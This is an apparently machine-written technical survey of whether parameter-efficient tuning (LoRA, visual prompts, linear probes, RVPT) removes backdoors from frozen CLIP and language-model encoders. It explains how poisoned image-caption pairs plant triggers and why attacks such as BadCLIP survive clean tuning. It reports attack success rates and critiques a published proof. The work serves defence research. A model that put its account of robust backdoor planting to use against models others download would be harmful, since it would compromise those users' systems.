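# Whether parameter-efficient tuning can remove a backdoor from a frozen base model

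## The backdoored encoder, the small tuned part and the task

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, which makes an encoder a good starting point for tasks such as sorting photographs and flagging abusive messages. Training an encoder from scratch takes millions of examples, so most developers download one that someone else trained and adapt it.

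A backdoor is a hidden rule in such a network that makes it give an output an attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on other inputs. Anyone who downloads the encoder also gets the backdoor.

Developers traditionally adapt an encoder by retraining all of its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Parameter-efficient tuning keeps those weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones, often under one per cent of the total. This saves memory and storage and suits small datasets. It also leaves the weights that carry the backdoor unchanged, so any protection has to come from the added weights.

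### The attacker and the defender

The attacker publishes a model and then has no control over what it is used for. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, describe a provider who releases a backdoored copy of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, for others to download. The attacker need not have built the original, since anyone can take a public checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), alter it and host it again, as Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *CleanCLIP*. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, assume that the attacker sees neither the data nor the training procedure of the later task.

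The defender is the person who downloads the infected model. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) give this person full control over the model's repair and a few trusted labelled images from the task at hand, but not the original training data, since CLIP's has never been public. Zhang and colleagues have in mind institutions that work on rare diseases or industrial inspection, where privacy or scarcity keeps the labelled set small. They usually allow 16 images per class, or "16 shots", which is 16,000 images for the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday objects, and 592 for a set of 37 pet breeds.

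Users of language models can be in the same position. *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, knows nothing about the triggers, freezes the downloaded weights and trains only new layers. The new layers start from random values, so they are clean. But the trusted samples contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly penalise the bad behaviour. Plain tuning can therefore reach good accuracy and leave the backdoor working.

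### CLIP and the banana

Most of the image experiments use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into the same embedding space. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

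To classify images, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a banana", and runs each through the text encoder. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images. Small differences in similarity can become large differences in probability, because CLIP first multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues cap at 100. At the cap, a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes one class about 150 times as likely as another.

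An attacker plants a backdoor by adding poisoned image-caption pairs to the training data. To make them, the attacker takes photographs of assorted things, puts the trigger on each, and replaces their captions with captions for the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive, such as "banana". Training pulls each image towards its caption, as it does for clean pairs. Because the trigger is what these images have in common, the encoder learns to associate it with "banana".

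Training could fit the bad pairs by moving the caption embeddings instead, which would leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis pair the triggered images with many different captions for the target, so that shifting the embedding of the triggered image is easier than shifting those of all the captions. With only 300 bad pairs among 3 million, zero-shot classification assigned about half of the triggered images to the target class.

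Bansal and colleagues created what has become the standard test case. They trained OpenAI's public CLIP further on 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a collection of web images and their descriptions. In 1,500 of these pairs, the image contained a trigger and the caption mentioned a banana, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, while the share of triggered images that CLIP classified as bananas rose from 0% to 94.6%. A user who checks only ordinary accuracy is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues reuse the method with a different image encoder and six kinds of trigger. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a newer attack on the same family of models, also works at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

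The trigger has a large effect on the embeddings. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on poisoned data, added a trigger to 500 ImageNet photographs and compared each one's embedding with that of the original. The average distance, defined as 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned one, which corresponds to similarities of about 0.80 and 0.19. The embeddings of the triggered photographs also formed their own cluster, regardless of what the photographs showed.

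### The triggers

Six image attacks recur in the experiments:

- BadNet pastes a small patch, 16 pixels on a side, at a random place in the image.
- Blended mixes a faint layer of noise into the whole picture, at 20% strength.
- WaNet bends the picture slightly and adds no visible pattern.
- ISSBA uses a second neural network to hide a short string in the pixels, so the pattern differs from image to image.
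- TrojVQA needs two keys at once, a patch in the image and a trigger word in the accompanying text.
- BadCLIP optimises its pattern against CLIP's own image and text embeddings.

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP to survive a clean-up. They adjust the trigger until images that carry it lie close to banana captions in the embedding space even before any poisoning, so planting the backdoor takes only slight changes to the weights. They also push those images towards the embeddings of real banana photographs, so that later training on clean banana images conflicts less with the backdoor. *BadCLIP* (2023), by Bai, Gao and colleagues, describes a different attack, which plants the backdoor through learned prompts. From here on, BadCLIP means the attack of Liang and colleagues.

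Text triggers are simpler. Kim and colleagues use rare letter strings such as "cf" or "mn", as in "I love the cf movie"; other attacks insert a fixed sentence, which looks less out of place. Kim and colleagues are most concerned with task-agnostic attacks on language encoders, where the attacker does not know which labels the user will choose. Some of these attacks force the encoder to output a preset vector for any text containing the trigger, and the answer is then whichever label that vector falls under in the user's task.

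### Where the small parameters go

Most of these encoders are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. An extra class token collects information about the whole image, and its final value becomes the embedding. In every layer, attention updates each token using a weighted average of information from the tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. The added parameters can be placed at several points in this process, and their position limits what they can change.

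Visual prompts are extra tokens added alongside the image patches. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a shallow version, which adds them only at the first layer, and a deep version, which adds a new set at every layer. With 50 prompts in a transformer of 86 million parameters, the shallow version trains about 38,000 parameters and the deep version about 460,000, or 0.04% and 0.53% of the total. The model's weights stay frozen, but its tokens can now attend to the prompts, which leaves less attention for the patches. Visual prompts can therefore change the image embedding itself. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) also covers a variant in which a small network generates new prompts for each image.

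Prefixes do much the same for language models: they add trainable tokens at the input and in the hidden layers.

Adapters are small networks inside the transformer layers. Each one reduces a token's vector h to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function σ, expands the result to the original size and adds it to h. The vector becomes h + U·σ(D·h), where D and U are the trained matrices. An adapter can therefore correct each token's vector directly, and the correction depends on that vector.

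*LoRA* (Hu and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. B usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the downloaded one. A 768-by-768 W has 589,824 entries, and a rank-8 LoRA for it trains 12,288. At that rank, BAx can change the output in at most eight independent directions. It can cancel a trigger's contribution at that matrix only if those directions span the contribution.

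Text prompts are inputs to CLIP's text encoder. The CoOp method replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeps the class name. Training these vectors changes the caption embeddings, and therefore the boundaries between classes, but leaves every image embedding unchanged.

A linear probe, a linear layer on top of the encoder, discards the captions and learns new class boundaries from labelled images. It too leaves the image embeddings unchanged, and it limits the model to a fixed list of classes.

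Text prompts and linear layers therefore can't reliably tell a triggered dog from a triggered car if the two images have nearly the same embedding, because they only redraw the boundaries between classes. At most, they can keep both images from being classified as bananas. Parameters inside the image encoder can change how the embedding forms, but they still have to learn how from samples that contain no trigger.

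### Counting successes

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images on which the attack works, usually meaning that the model predicts the target class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is banana. If the model labels 620 images correctly, clean accuracy (CA) is 62%. To measure attack success rate (ASR), the tester sets aside the 100 real bananas, adds the trigger to the other 900 images and counts how many the model labels as bananas. If the count is 810, ASR is 90%. If a defence reduces the count to 27, ASR falls to 3%.

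Excluding the banana images matters most when ASR is low. If the tester had left them in and the model had classified them all correctly, the defended model would score 127 out of 1,000, or 12.7%, although the attack succeeded no more often. Bansal and colleagues count only images from outside the target class. On ImageNet, including the target class can shift ASR by at most 0.1 points because it is one class in a thousand, but with few classes it can badly distort a comparison. ASR also counts a triggered dog image labelled as a truck as a success for the defender, whereas poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered images labelled correctly, counts it as an error.

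Kim and colleagues define ASR differently for text. They make six copies of each sample, one per trigger, and count the attack as successful if any copy gets a wrong label where a clean model gets the right one. This measure is stricter for the defender than one with a single trigger and a single target, so ASR figures for text and images are not directly comparable.

### Suppression and erasure

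Let θ be the frozen weights and φ the added parameters. The defender tunes φ, leaving θ unchanged, so that the two together give a triggered image its true label. Removing φ therefore restores the downloaded encoder, including its backdoor. This kind of defence can achieve suppression, meaning the backdoor does not act while φ is in place, but not erasure, which would require removing the backdoor from θ.

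Jia and colleagues see an advantage in visual prompts because one stored copy of the base can serve many tasks, each with its own prompts. But if the base has a backdoor, each new set of prompts has to suppress it, and any program that reads the base's embeddings directly has no protection.

LoRA makes the distinction between the frozen base and the tuned part somewhat less clear, because users commonly merge the update into the base before they deploy the model, replacing W with W + BA (*BaLoRA*, 2026). This changes the weights on disk, but the merged model computes the same function as the two parts did together, and subtracting BA restores W. Merging makes the protection harder to detach by accident, but it is not in itself evidence that the backdoor has been erased.

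The usual full-model comparison is CleanCLIP, a defence proposed by Bansal and colleagues. It retrains both of CLIP's encoders on clean image-caption pairs (250,000 in the standard test case). It adds a term to CLIP's training objective that matches each image, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself. The encoders therefore also learn about images and text separately, which is meant to weaken the link between trigger and caption. CleanCLIP changes θ, so it could in principle erase a backdoor, but it needs far more data and computation than tuning a few prompts.

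*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which a third-party LoRA adapter carries a backdoor into a clean language model. This is a different problem because the defender has a clean model to compare against and can remove the backdoor by removing the adapter. When the base model is infected, removing the small tuned part brings back any backdoor that tuning had suppressed.

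## What ordinary clean tuning leaves in place

The baseline for any defence is ordinary tuning, which trains the added parameters on the clean samples with the usual loss. A purpose-built defence deserves credit only for making the trigger work less often than it does after this tuning. Ordinary tuning alone gives anything from almost complete protection to none, depending on the attack, the task and which parameters the defender trains.

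### The missing signal

Tuning adjusts the added parameters φ to reduce the task loss,

L(φ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ, φ), yᵢ).

Here f is the whole model, θ the frozen weights, (xᵢ, yᵢ) the labelled clean samples, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. None of the xᵢ contains the trigger. Two settings of φ that give the same outputs on the clean samples therefore have the same loss, even if the model ignores the trigger under one and the backdoor still works under the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, plain visual prompts fail as a defence because they can't learn to suppress a feature that no training image contains.

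Training a linear classifier on clean samples can leave a trigger's effect unchanged. Let the score for class k be wₖ·h, where h is the embedding and wₖ is a trained vector. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for wₖ from one sample is (pₖ − yₖ)h, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Each training step therefore adds a weighted sum of clean embeddings to wₖ. Suppose the trigger adds a vector t to the embedding. If t is orthogonal to every clean embedding, training does not change wₖ·t, the trigger's effect on the score.

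Real triggers overlap with clean features to some degree, so clean training can weaken or strengthen the response to them as a side effect. If t points in a direction that real bananas share, training on photographs of bananas raises the banana score of every triggered image.

Full tuning, which retrains all the weights, has the same gap in its data. If the trigger is the rare string "mn" and the clean text never contains it, the loss on that text gives no gradient for the string's input vector. Full tuning can still break a backdoor, because clean and triggered inputs pass through the same later layers, and large changes there may affect how the model handles both. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an old association while learning something else.

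Clean training can do little to disturb a trigger, even when the labels are random. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) took backdoored language models and tuned a few added parameters on clean text with random labels. This kept the models' confidence low on ordinary text, but confidence on triggered text remained high. Zhao and colleagues therefore rejected any input on which the tuned model was too confident, a defense that depends on the link between trigger and label surviving the tuning. For one LoRA-tuned model, it cut attack success rate (ASR) from 99.70% to 7.92%.

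### Plain visual prompts against BadCLIP

Zhang and colleagues took a CLIP model that carried the BadCLIP backdoor and tuned deep visual prompts on 16 ImageNet images per class. The attack success rate fell from 99.83% to 98.14%. Clean accuracy rose from 61.33% to 64.32%, so a user who tested the model only on ordinary images would see an improvement.

The prompts could change the image embedding, but the clean task barely rewarded changing its response to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of ImageNet photographs with those of altered copies, some carrying the trigger and others with noise, blur, colour changes or a horizontal flip. In CLIP's deeper layers, the copies were much further from the originals than in a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and plain prompt tuning did not fix this. After tuning, triggered images still formed their own cluster, whatever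 they showed.

Plain prompts did better in two other uses of a backdoored CLIP, captioning and image search. In captioning, the encoder supplied images to the language model LLaVA-1.5, and the attack succeeded if the caption mentioned the target class. Prompt tuning lowered ASR from 95.12% to 81.21%. For image search, Zhang and colleagues added one triggered image to the collection and measured how often it reached the top ten results for captions of the target class. Prompt tuning lowered that rate from 74.67% to 22.67%. The top-ten cut-off makes the repair look more complete than it was, because the triggered image still ranked on average about 27% of the way down the list of candidates, compared with 9% before tuning and 96% in a clean model.

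### Why a linear probe stops some attacks

A linear probe works well against four of the attacks, even though it leaves every image embedding unchanged. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

| Attack | No defence | Linear probe | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 82.69 | 3.05 | 23.79 |
| Blended | 98.52 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| ISSBA | 60.01 | 0.08 | 15.62 |
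| WaNet | 87.18 | 0.65 | 11.10 |
| TrojVQA | 99.75 | – | 85.64 |
| BadCLIP | 99.83 | 99.70 | 89.70 |

The probe beats CleanCLIP, the full-model baseline, on BadNet, ISSBA and WaNet, but lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. It has almost no effect against BadCLIP. Zhang and colleagues could not test it on TrojVQA because that attack needs CLIP's text encoder.

The likely explanation is that an ordinary attack ties the trigger to banana captions, which the probe discards. The attack doesn't require triggered images to have embeddings like those of banana photographs, so they can easily fall outside the boundary that the probe learns from such photographs. BadCLIP's trigger, however, brings images close to real bananas in the embedding space, so the probe responds to it too, as in the linear example where t pointed in a direction that bananas share.

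Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, that the probe does not remove the trigger feature and that BadCLIP's trigger aligns with features of real images. The rest of this account is an inference from how the attacks work. Measuring how close triggered images lie to real bananas under each attack could test it.

Other figures confirm that the probe redirects the damage without repairing it. On images with the BadNet patch, it gives the true label only 28.02% of the time, while a clean CLIP manages 58.29%. Since only about 3% of these images come out as bananas, roughly two-thirds get some other wrong label. On Blended images, poisoned accuracy is 14.94%. CleanCLIP does better on both, at 39.66% and 46.12%, even though its ASR on BadNet is higher. (For BadCLIP, Zhang and colleagues give the probe a poisoned accuracy of 5.64%. That can't come from the same model and images as an ASR of 99.70%,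 because the two add up to more than 100%.)

The protection also varies with the encoder and the dataset. The table uses ViT-B/32. The probe leaves BadNet at 7.11% on ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches, and at 23.48% on the larger ViT-L/14. The backdoor was stronger in those two models to begin with, so encoder size may not be the cause. The probe leaves BadNet at 16.05% on the 37 pet breeds and Blended at 12.82% on Caltech101, which has 101 kinds of object.

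Retraining the encoder helps against BadCLIP, but only with the right data. When Zhang and colleagues put a linear layer on the image encoder and trained both on labelled ImageNet images, ASR fell to 10.09%. The probe has the same kind of layer, so the gain probably comes from changing the encoder, although full tuning also used much more labelled data. When they instead retrained all of CLIP on clean image-caption pairs from CC3M, ASR was still 92.50%, and clean accuracy fell to 54.50%. Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between CC3M and the task, saying that the features that help match web captions are not the ones that separate ImageNet's classes.

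### LoRA and full tuning on language models

In *PETA*, Hong and Wang (2023) poisoned the base language model with an attack that anticipates parameter-efficient tuning. They found that the backdoor survived when a user froze the model and trained LoRA or adapters on clean text. According to their paper, Gu and colleagues (2023) instead had the attacker poison the added weights, which the user then trained further.

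Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker needs no such preparation. They planted backdoors in three language models, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, by full tuning on a stand-in dataset, since a real attacker may not have the user's data. They added the trigger to between 800 and 1,500 samples that already had the target label. Before any clean tuning, every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then tuned each model on the user's clean data to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or product reviews (CR), or to decide whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

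The table shows the remaining ASR in per cent, with full tuning first and LoRA second. The two triggers are the string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie".

| Model and trigger | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 77.63 / 99.70 | 43.17 / 92.58 | 99.62 / 100 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 / 100 | 27.72 / 84.20 | 100 / 100 |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 13.75 / 99.74 | 46.08 / 99.93 | 99.86 / 100 |
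| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 / 87.09 | 20.30 / 98.82 | 98.33 / 99.81 |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 33.66 / 100 | 99.58 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 / 100 | 90.23 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

LoRA never brings ASR below 84%. Full tuning often does much better on the two sentiment tasks, but it fails on CoLA with every model and on CR with LLaMA. Even a good result for full tuning, such as an ASR of 13.75%, means that about one triggered review in seven still gets the attacker's label, though some of those are ordinary mistakes.

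It is unclear why full tuning fails on CoLA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning overwrites more when the user's data differ from the attacker's, and some of their results fit this explanation. With LLaMA and the trigger sentence, full tuning on SST-2 left ASR at 14.19% when the attacker had used a different set of film reviews, and at 99.67% when the attacker had also used SST-2. But with BERT and the trigger "mn", ASR was higher when the attacker had used different reviews (77.63%) than when the attacker had used SST-2 (45.80%). For CoLA, the attacker had used film reviews labelled by sentiment, which is a different task. If a difference in data were enough, the backdoor should have been easiest to remove on CoLA.

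A third trigger, which rewrites the text into a fixed grammatical structure without adding any particular word, gives some support to the missing-signal argument. On SST-2, this attack still succeeded between 71% and 79% of the time after LoRA, less often than with either of the other triggers. With BERT on CoLA, ASR after LoRA was 16.45%, which could be mostly ordinary mistakes in a model that gets 78% of clean sentences right. Zhao and colleagues point out that clean text may already contain the same structures. If so, some clean samples carry the trigger with labels that contradict the attacker's, and ordinary tuning penalises the backdoor directly. The CR results fit this explanation less well, because the attack stayed above 94% after LoRA with all three models.

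Full tuning has also failed on a vision transformer. *Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor that degrades the output of a model trained on several image tasks, such as removing rain from a photograph or dividing a scene into labelled regions. On the labelling task, the trigger cut the model's score by about 90%, and it still cut the score by 73% after five epochs of full tuning on all the clean data for that task. Rain removal recovered further. The trigger cut one measure of image quality by 54% after tuning on 1% of the clean data, 52% after 10%, and 16% after all of it. A defender with a small sample would have seen almost no improvement on either task.

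### Too few parameters, or too weak an update

Researchers disagree about why LoRA leaves so much more of the backdoor than full tuning does. The older explanation is that LoRA trains too few parameters. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a RoBERTa model whose backdoor makes triggered text produce a preset output vector. After parameter-efficient tuning, the output is still close to that vector, whereas full tuning moves it far enough away for the model to predict the true label. They conclude that the number of neurons trained on clean samples matters.

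Zhao and colleagues make a similar case by comparing two kinds of prompt tuning. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, P-tuning v1 left an average attack success rate of 90.43% over the three triggers, and P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters, left 58.83%. But v2 also places its trained vectors in every layer rather than only at the input, so the number of parameters isn't the only difference.

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) offers a theoretical version of the argument, based on the information bottleneck. In that theory, training shapes an intermediate representation X̂ of the input X so as to minimise

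I(X; X̂) − β I(X̂; Y),

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Y is the label and β sets the balance between the two terms. A good representation keeps what helps to predict the label and drops the rest. The paper argues that poisoning forms a representation that keeps the trigger, and that tuning a few parameters may leave that representation unchanged.

This is plausible, but the formula doesn't establish it, because nothing in the formula depends on how many parameters the user trains. Both terms are averages over the training inputs, so if none of those inputs contains the trigger, neither term depends on how the model responds to the trigger. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect full tuning to be more likely than LoRA to remove the backdoor. Full tuning may forget more simply because it changes more of the model.

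Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, attribute LoRA's failure to remove backdoors to the strength and direction of its update. They reject the idea that the main cause is low rank, meaning the small number of independent directions in the update. In their view, LoRA could suppress a backdoor in one of two ways. It could cancel the trigger's contribution, but it would need to find the trigger's direction, which clean data don't reveal. Or it could strengthen the evidence for the true label until that evidence outweighs the trigger, which is the approach they analyse.

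### How strong an update would have to be

The analysis treats the model as a single linear classifier. W is the frozen weight matrix, ΔW the LoRA update (the product BA), and s a factor that multiplies the update, so the tuned weights are W + sΔW. Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with the trigger, both scaled to length 1. The quantity of interest is the margin, the score of the true label minus the score of the attacker's target:

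M = c·(Wx′) + s c·(ΔWx′).

The vector c has a 1 for the true label, a −1 for the target and zeros elsewhere. If M is positive, the model scores the true label higher than the target.

Six more quantities describe the contest:

- σ_pre is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any input.
- σ_Δ is the same for ΔW.
- ρ_bd measures how hard the frozen weights push the triggered input towards the target, as a fraction of the largest push possible, ‖c‖σ_pre.
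- ρ_cl measures how hard the update pushes the clean input towards its true label, as a fraction of ‖c‖σ_Δ.
- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change that push, as a fraction of the same maximum.
- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr, the part of the push that is sure to remain when the trigger is present.

The update's push on the triggered input equals its push on the clean input plus whatever the trigger changes, so it is at least ρ_eff‖c‖σ_Δ. If the frozen weights push the other way with strength ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre, then

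M ≥ ‖c‖(s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre).

When ρ_eff is above zero, the right-hand side is positive for every s greater than

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

In an invented example with ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_eff = 0.25, σ_pre = 20 and σ_Δ = 0.5, the ratio ρ_bd/ρ_eff is 2 and σ_pre/σ_Δ is 40, so s* = 80. In practice s is α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting the user chooses. Luong and Chen trained plain LoRA with α = 16 and a rank of 8 or 16, so s was 2 or 1. At s = 2, the update in the example could push with a strength of at most 1 (in units of ‖c‖) against a backdoor that pushes with a strength of 10.

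The published proof has a gap. Luong and Chen assume that the frozen weights push towards the target with *at least* the fraction ρ_bd of the maximum, because they want the backdoor to be effective. The proof then uses the opposite bound, that the push is *at most* that fraction, which doesn't follow from the assumption. Suppose the true fraction in the example is 0.9, which the assumption allows. At s = 100, well above the supposed threshold, the frozen weights push with a strength of 18, while the update guarantees only 100 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the backdoor can still work.

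There are two ways to repair the result. One is to define ρ_bd as the largest push over all the triggered inputs of interest, and the formula then holds unchanged. The other is to keep the original assumption and use the only upper limit that always applies, a fraction of 1. The guaranteed threshold is then σ_pre/(ρ_eff σ_Δ), or 160 in the example. Under that assumption, the update can succeed only if s exceeds 20, and it is certain to succeed if s exceeds 160. Between those values, success depends on the input. With either repair, a small update still needs heavy amplification.

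The threshold also does not guarantee a correct answer when there are more than two labels, because a third label could outscore both the true label and the target. Real language models are not linear classifiers, a limitation Luong and Chen acknowledge.

### Does the evidence favour strength over rank?

Rank does not appear in the formula for s*, so in principle even a rank-one update could suppress a backdoor. Rank may still matter indirectly, because an update with few independent directions can separate many labels only by small margins, which lowers ρ_cl and raises the threshold. SST-2, CR and CoLA have two labels each, so results on them would not show this effect.

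Luong and Chen's measurements support the claim that LoRA updates are weak. The largest singular value of the update was far below that of the frozen weights across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa models. The update's main direction also overlapped slightly with the leading directions of the frozen weights. Luong and Chen worry that those leading directions include some that respond to the trigger, in which case amplifying the update would also amplify part of the backdoor.

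They suggest that the updates stay weak because the poisoned models already perform well on the new task. For instance, a BERT model with the "mn" backdoor classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any tuning on them, so LoRA had little to improve. This explanation fits LLaMA poorly. On SST-2, LoRA raised the poisoned LLaMA's accuracy from 51%, about chance, to nearly 96%, yet ASR was still 100%. The explanation could still hold if the poisoned LLaMA already separated good reviews from bad ones but used the wrong decision threshold, which a small update could correct.

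Three variants of LoRA provide better evidence against rank as the main cause. PiSSA starts its added matrices from the strongest directions of the original weights, OLoRA starts from directions at right angles to one another, and DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. All three use low-rank matrices. For BERT with the "mn" trigger on SST-2, PiSSA left ASR at 42.57%, OLoRA at 35.09% and DoRA at 56.11%, compared with 99.70% for plain LoRA and 77.63% for full tuning. On CoLA, the three variants left ASR between 57% and 64%, compared with 99.62% for full tuning.

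These gains did not extend to other settings. With the trigger sentence, all three variants left BERT's ASR on SST-2 at 99.89% or higher, and with LLaMA and "mn" they left it above 91%. The comparison is also uneven, because Luong and Chen report the best of several of their own runs for the variants but took the figures for plain LoRA and full tuning from Zhao and colleagues. The results show that a low-rank update can sometimes disrupt a backdoor more than full tuning does, which is hard to reconcile with rank as the main cause. A cleaner test would raise the rank of plain LoRA while holding the strength of the update fixed.

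Strength is easier to test, because a user can amplify an update after training. Luong and Chen did this with plain LoRA on LLaMA, using SST-2 and the "mn" trigger. ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate values of s and then dropped sharply, as expected from the threshold. At very large values, such as s = 128, clean accuracy also fell. This makes the drop in ASR harder to interpret, because with only two labels, a damaged model that tends to choose the non-target label would also have a low ASR, even if it had learned nothing about the true label.

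Amplification is difficult to use as a defence on its own. A defender without triggered samples can see clean accuracy fall but can't tell whether ASR has dropped yet, and the right factor differs from layer to layer. Luong and Chen's method, RoRA, sets each layer's factor from the ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ and changes the training so that a smaller factor is enough.

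## Visual prompts that push features away from the frozen encoder

Plain visual prompts leave BadCLIP almost intact because the clean task requires little change in how the encoder responds to a trigger. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT; Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) penalizes features for staying close to those of the frozen encoder, so the prompts must change them substantially while still classifying clean images correctly. On ImageNet, this lowers BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) to 2.76%, compared with 98.14% for plain prompts.

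### The training procedure

The image encoder in the main experiments, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers. RVPT adds 50 trainable tokens at each of the last nine layers. That makes 50 × 768 × 9 = 345,600 trained parameters, about 0.27% of CLIP's 126 million. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up 1.4 megabytes.

Every training image goes through the encoder both with and without the prompts. Let hₗ(x) be the features of image x at layer l in the frozen encoder, and gₗ(x) the features at the same layer with the prompts in place. The penalty is their average cosine similarity over the prompted layers:

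R(x) = (1/9) Σₗ cos(gₗ(x), hₗ(x)), for l = 4 to 12.

The prompts have no counterpart in the frozen encoder, so the comparison covers only the image's own features.

Classification works as it does in ordinary CLIP. Let z(x) be the final image embedding with the prompts in place, tₖ the embedding of the caption "a photo of a" followed by the name of class k, and τ CLIP's learned scaling factor. The probability of class k is

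pₖ(x) = exp(τ cos(z(x), tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(z(x), tⱼ)).

For N labelled images, training minimises

L(φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α R(xᵢ)],

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of the true label and α sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues use α = 2 and train for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. One training step looks like this:

1. Run a batch of images through the first three layers. The result is the same with and without prompts, so one pass is enough.
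2. Continue through layers 4 to 12 without prompts and store the features as fixed references.
3. Continue from layer 3 again, this time with the prompts.
4. Compute the loss and update the prompts, leaving everything else frozen.

The captions need only one pass through the text encoder, because RVPT doesn't train that encoder. After training, the user keeps the prompts and no longer needs the reference pass.

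### Why repulsion might remove a trigger

Because the defender doesn't know which features carry the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues try to discard every feature the task doesn't need. The penalty pushes against all the frozen features, while the classification loss preserves the ones that help tell the classes apart. If the trigger depends on other features, it should lose its effect.

An invented example shows what this argument requires. Suppose the frozen encoder represents a clean image as (0.6, 0.8), where the first number helps identify the class and the second records something irrelevant, such as background texture, and suppose the prompts can multiply the second number by a factor b. At b = 1, the cosine similarity to the original representation is 1. At b = 0, the second number is removed and the similarity falls to 0.6, which reduces the penalty and leaves the class information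 intact. A trigger that works by adding to the second number then has no effect.

If we add a third number that is zero for every clean image and large when the trigger is present, nothing the prompts do to that number affects R, because R compares only the features of clean images. The gap described for ordinary tuning therefore remains. Repulsion can remove a trigger's effect only if the trigger shares part of its path through the encoder with features that appear in clean images and that the task doesn't need.

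BadCLIP is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Its trigger moves images close to real bananas in the embedding space, and ImageNet has a banana class, so classification depends on some banana features. If the trigger worked only through those features, the classification loss would keep it working. The low ASR suggests that the trigger moves images into the banana region largely through features that aren't needed to classify real bananas.

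In the same example, setting b = −1 changes the features to (0.6, −0.8) and lowers the similarity to −0.28, which is less than when the background feature is absent. Minimising cosine similarity therefore favours reversing an unneeded feature over deleting it. A reversed trigger might push images away from "banana", which would also lower ASR, but the encoder would still be responding to the trigger. Putting a floor, or margin, on the penalty would weaken this incentive.

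### What a prompt can change inside a layer

The prompts have to do all this through attention. In one attention head, a token's output o is a weighted average of vectors from the image's tokens. Adding prompts changes it to

o′ = (1 − β)o + βu,

where β is the share of attention that goes to the prompts and u is the weighted average of the vectors they supply. The formula follows from the way attention divides a fixed total among the tokens: whatever the prompts take, the image's tokens lose in proportion.

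Suppose a trigger patch receives 60% of the class token's attention and the rest of the image receives 40%. If prompts are added and take 90%, the trigger keeps 6% and the rest of the image 4%. The direct influence of both falls to a tenth of what it was, so their ratio stays the same. At the first layer that has prompts, a head therefore can't weaken the trigger patch more than the rest of the image by shifting attention to the prompts.

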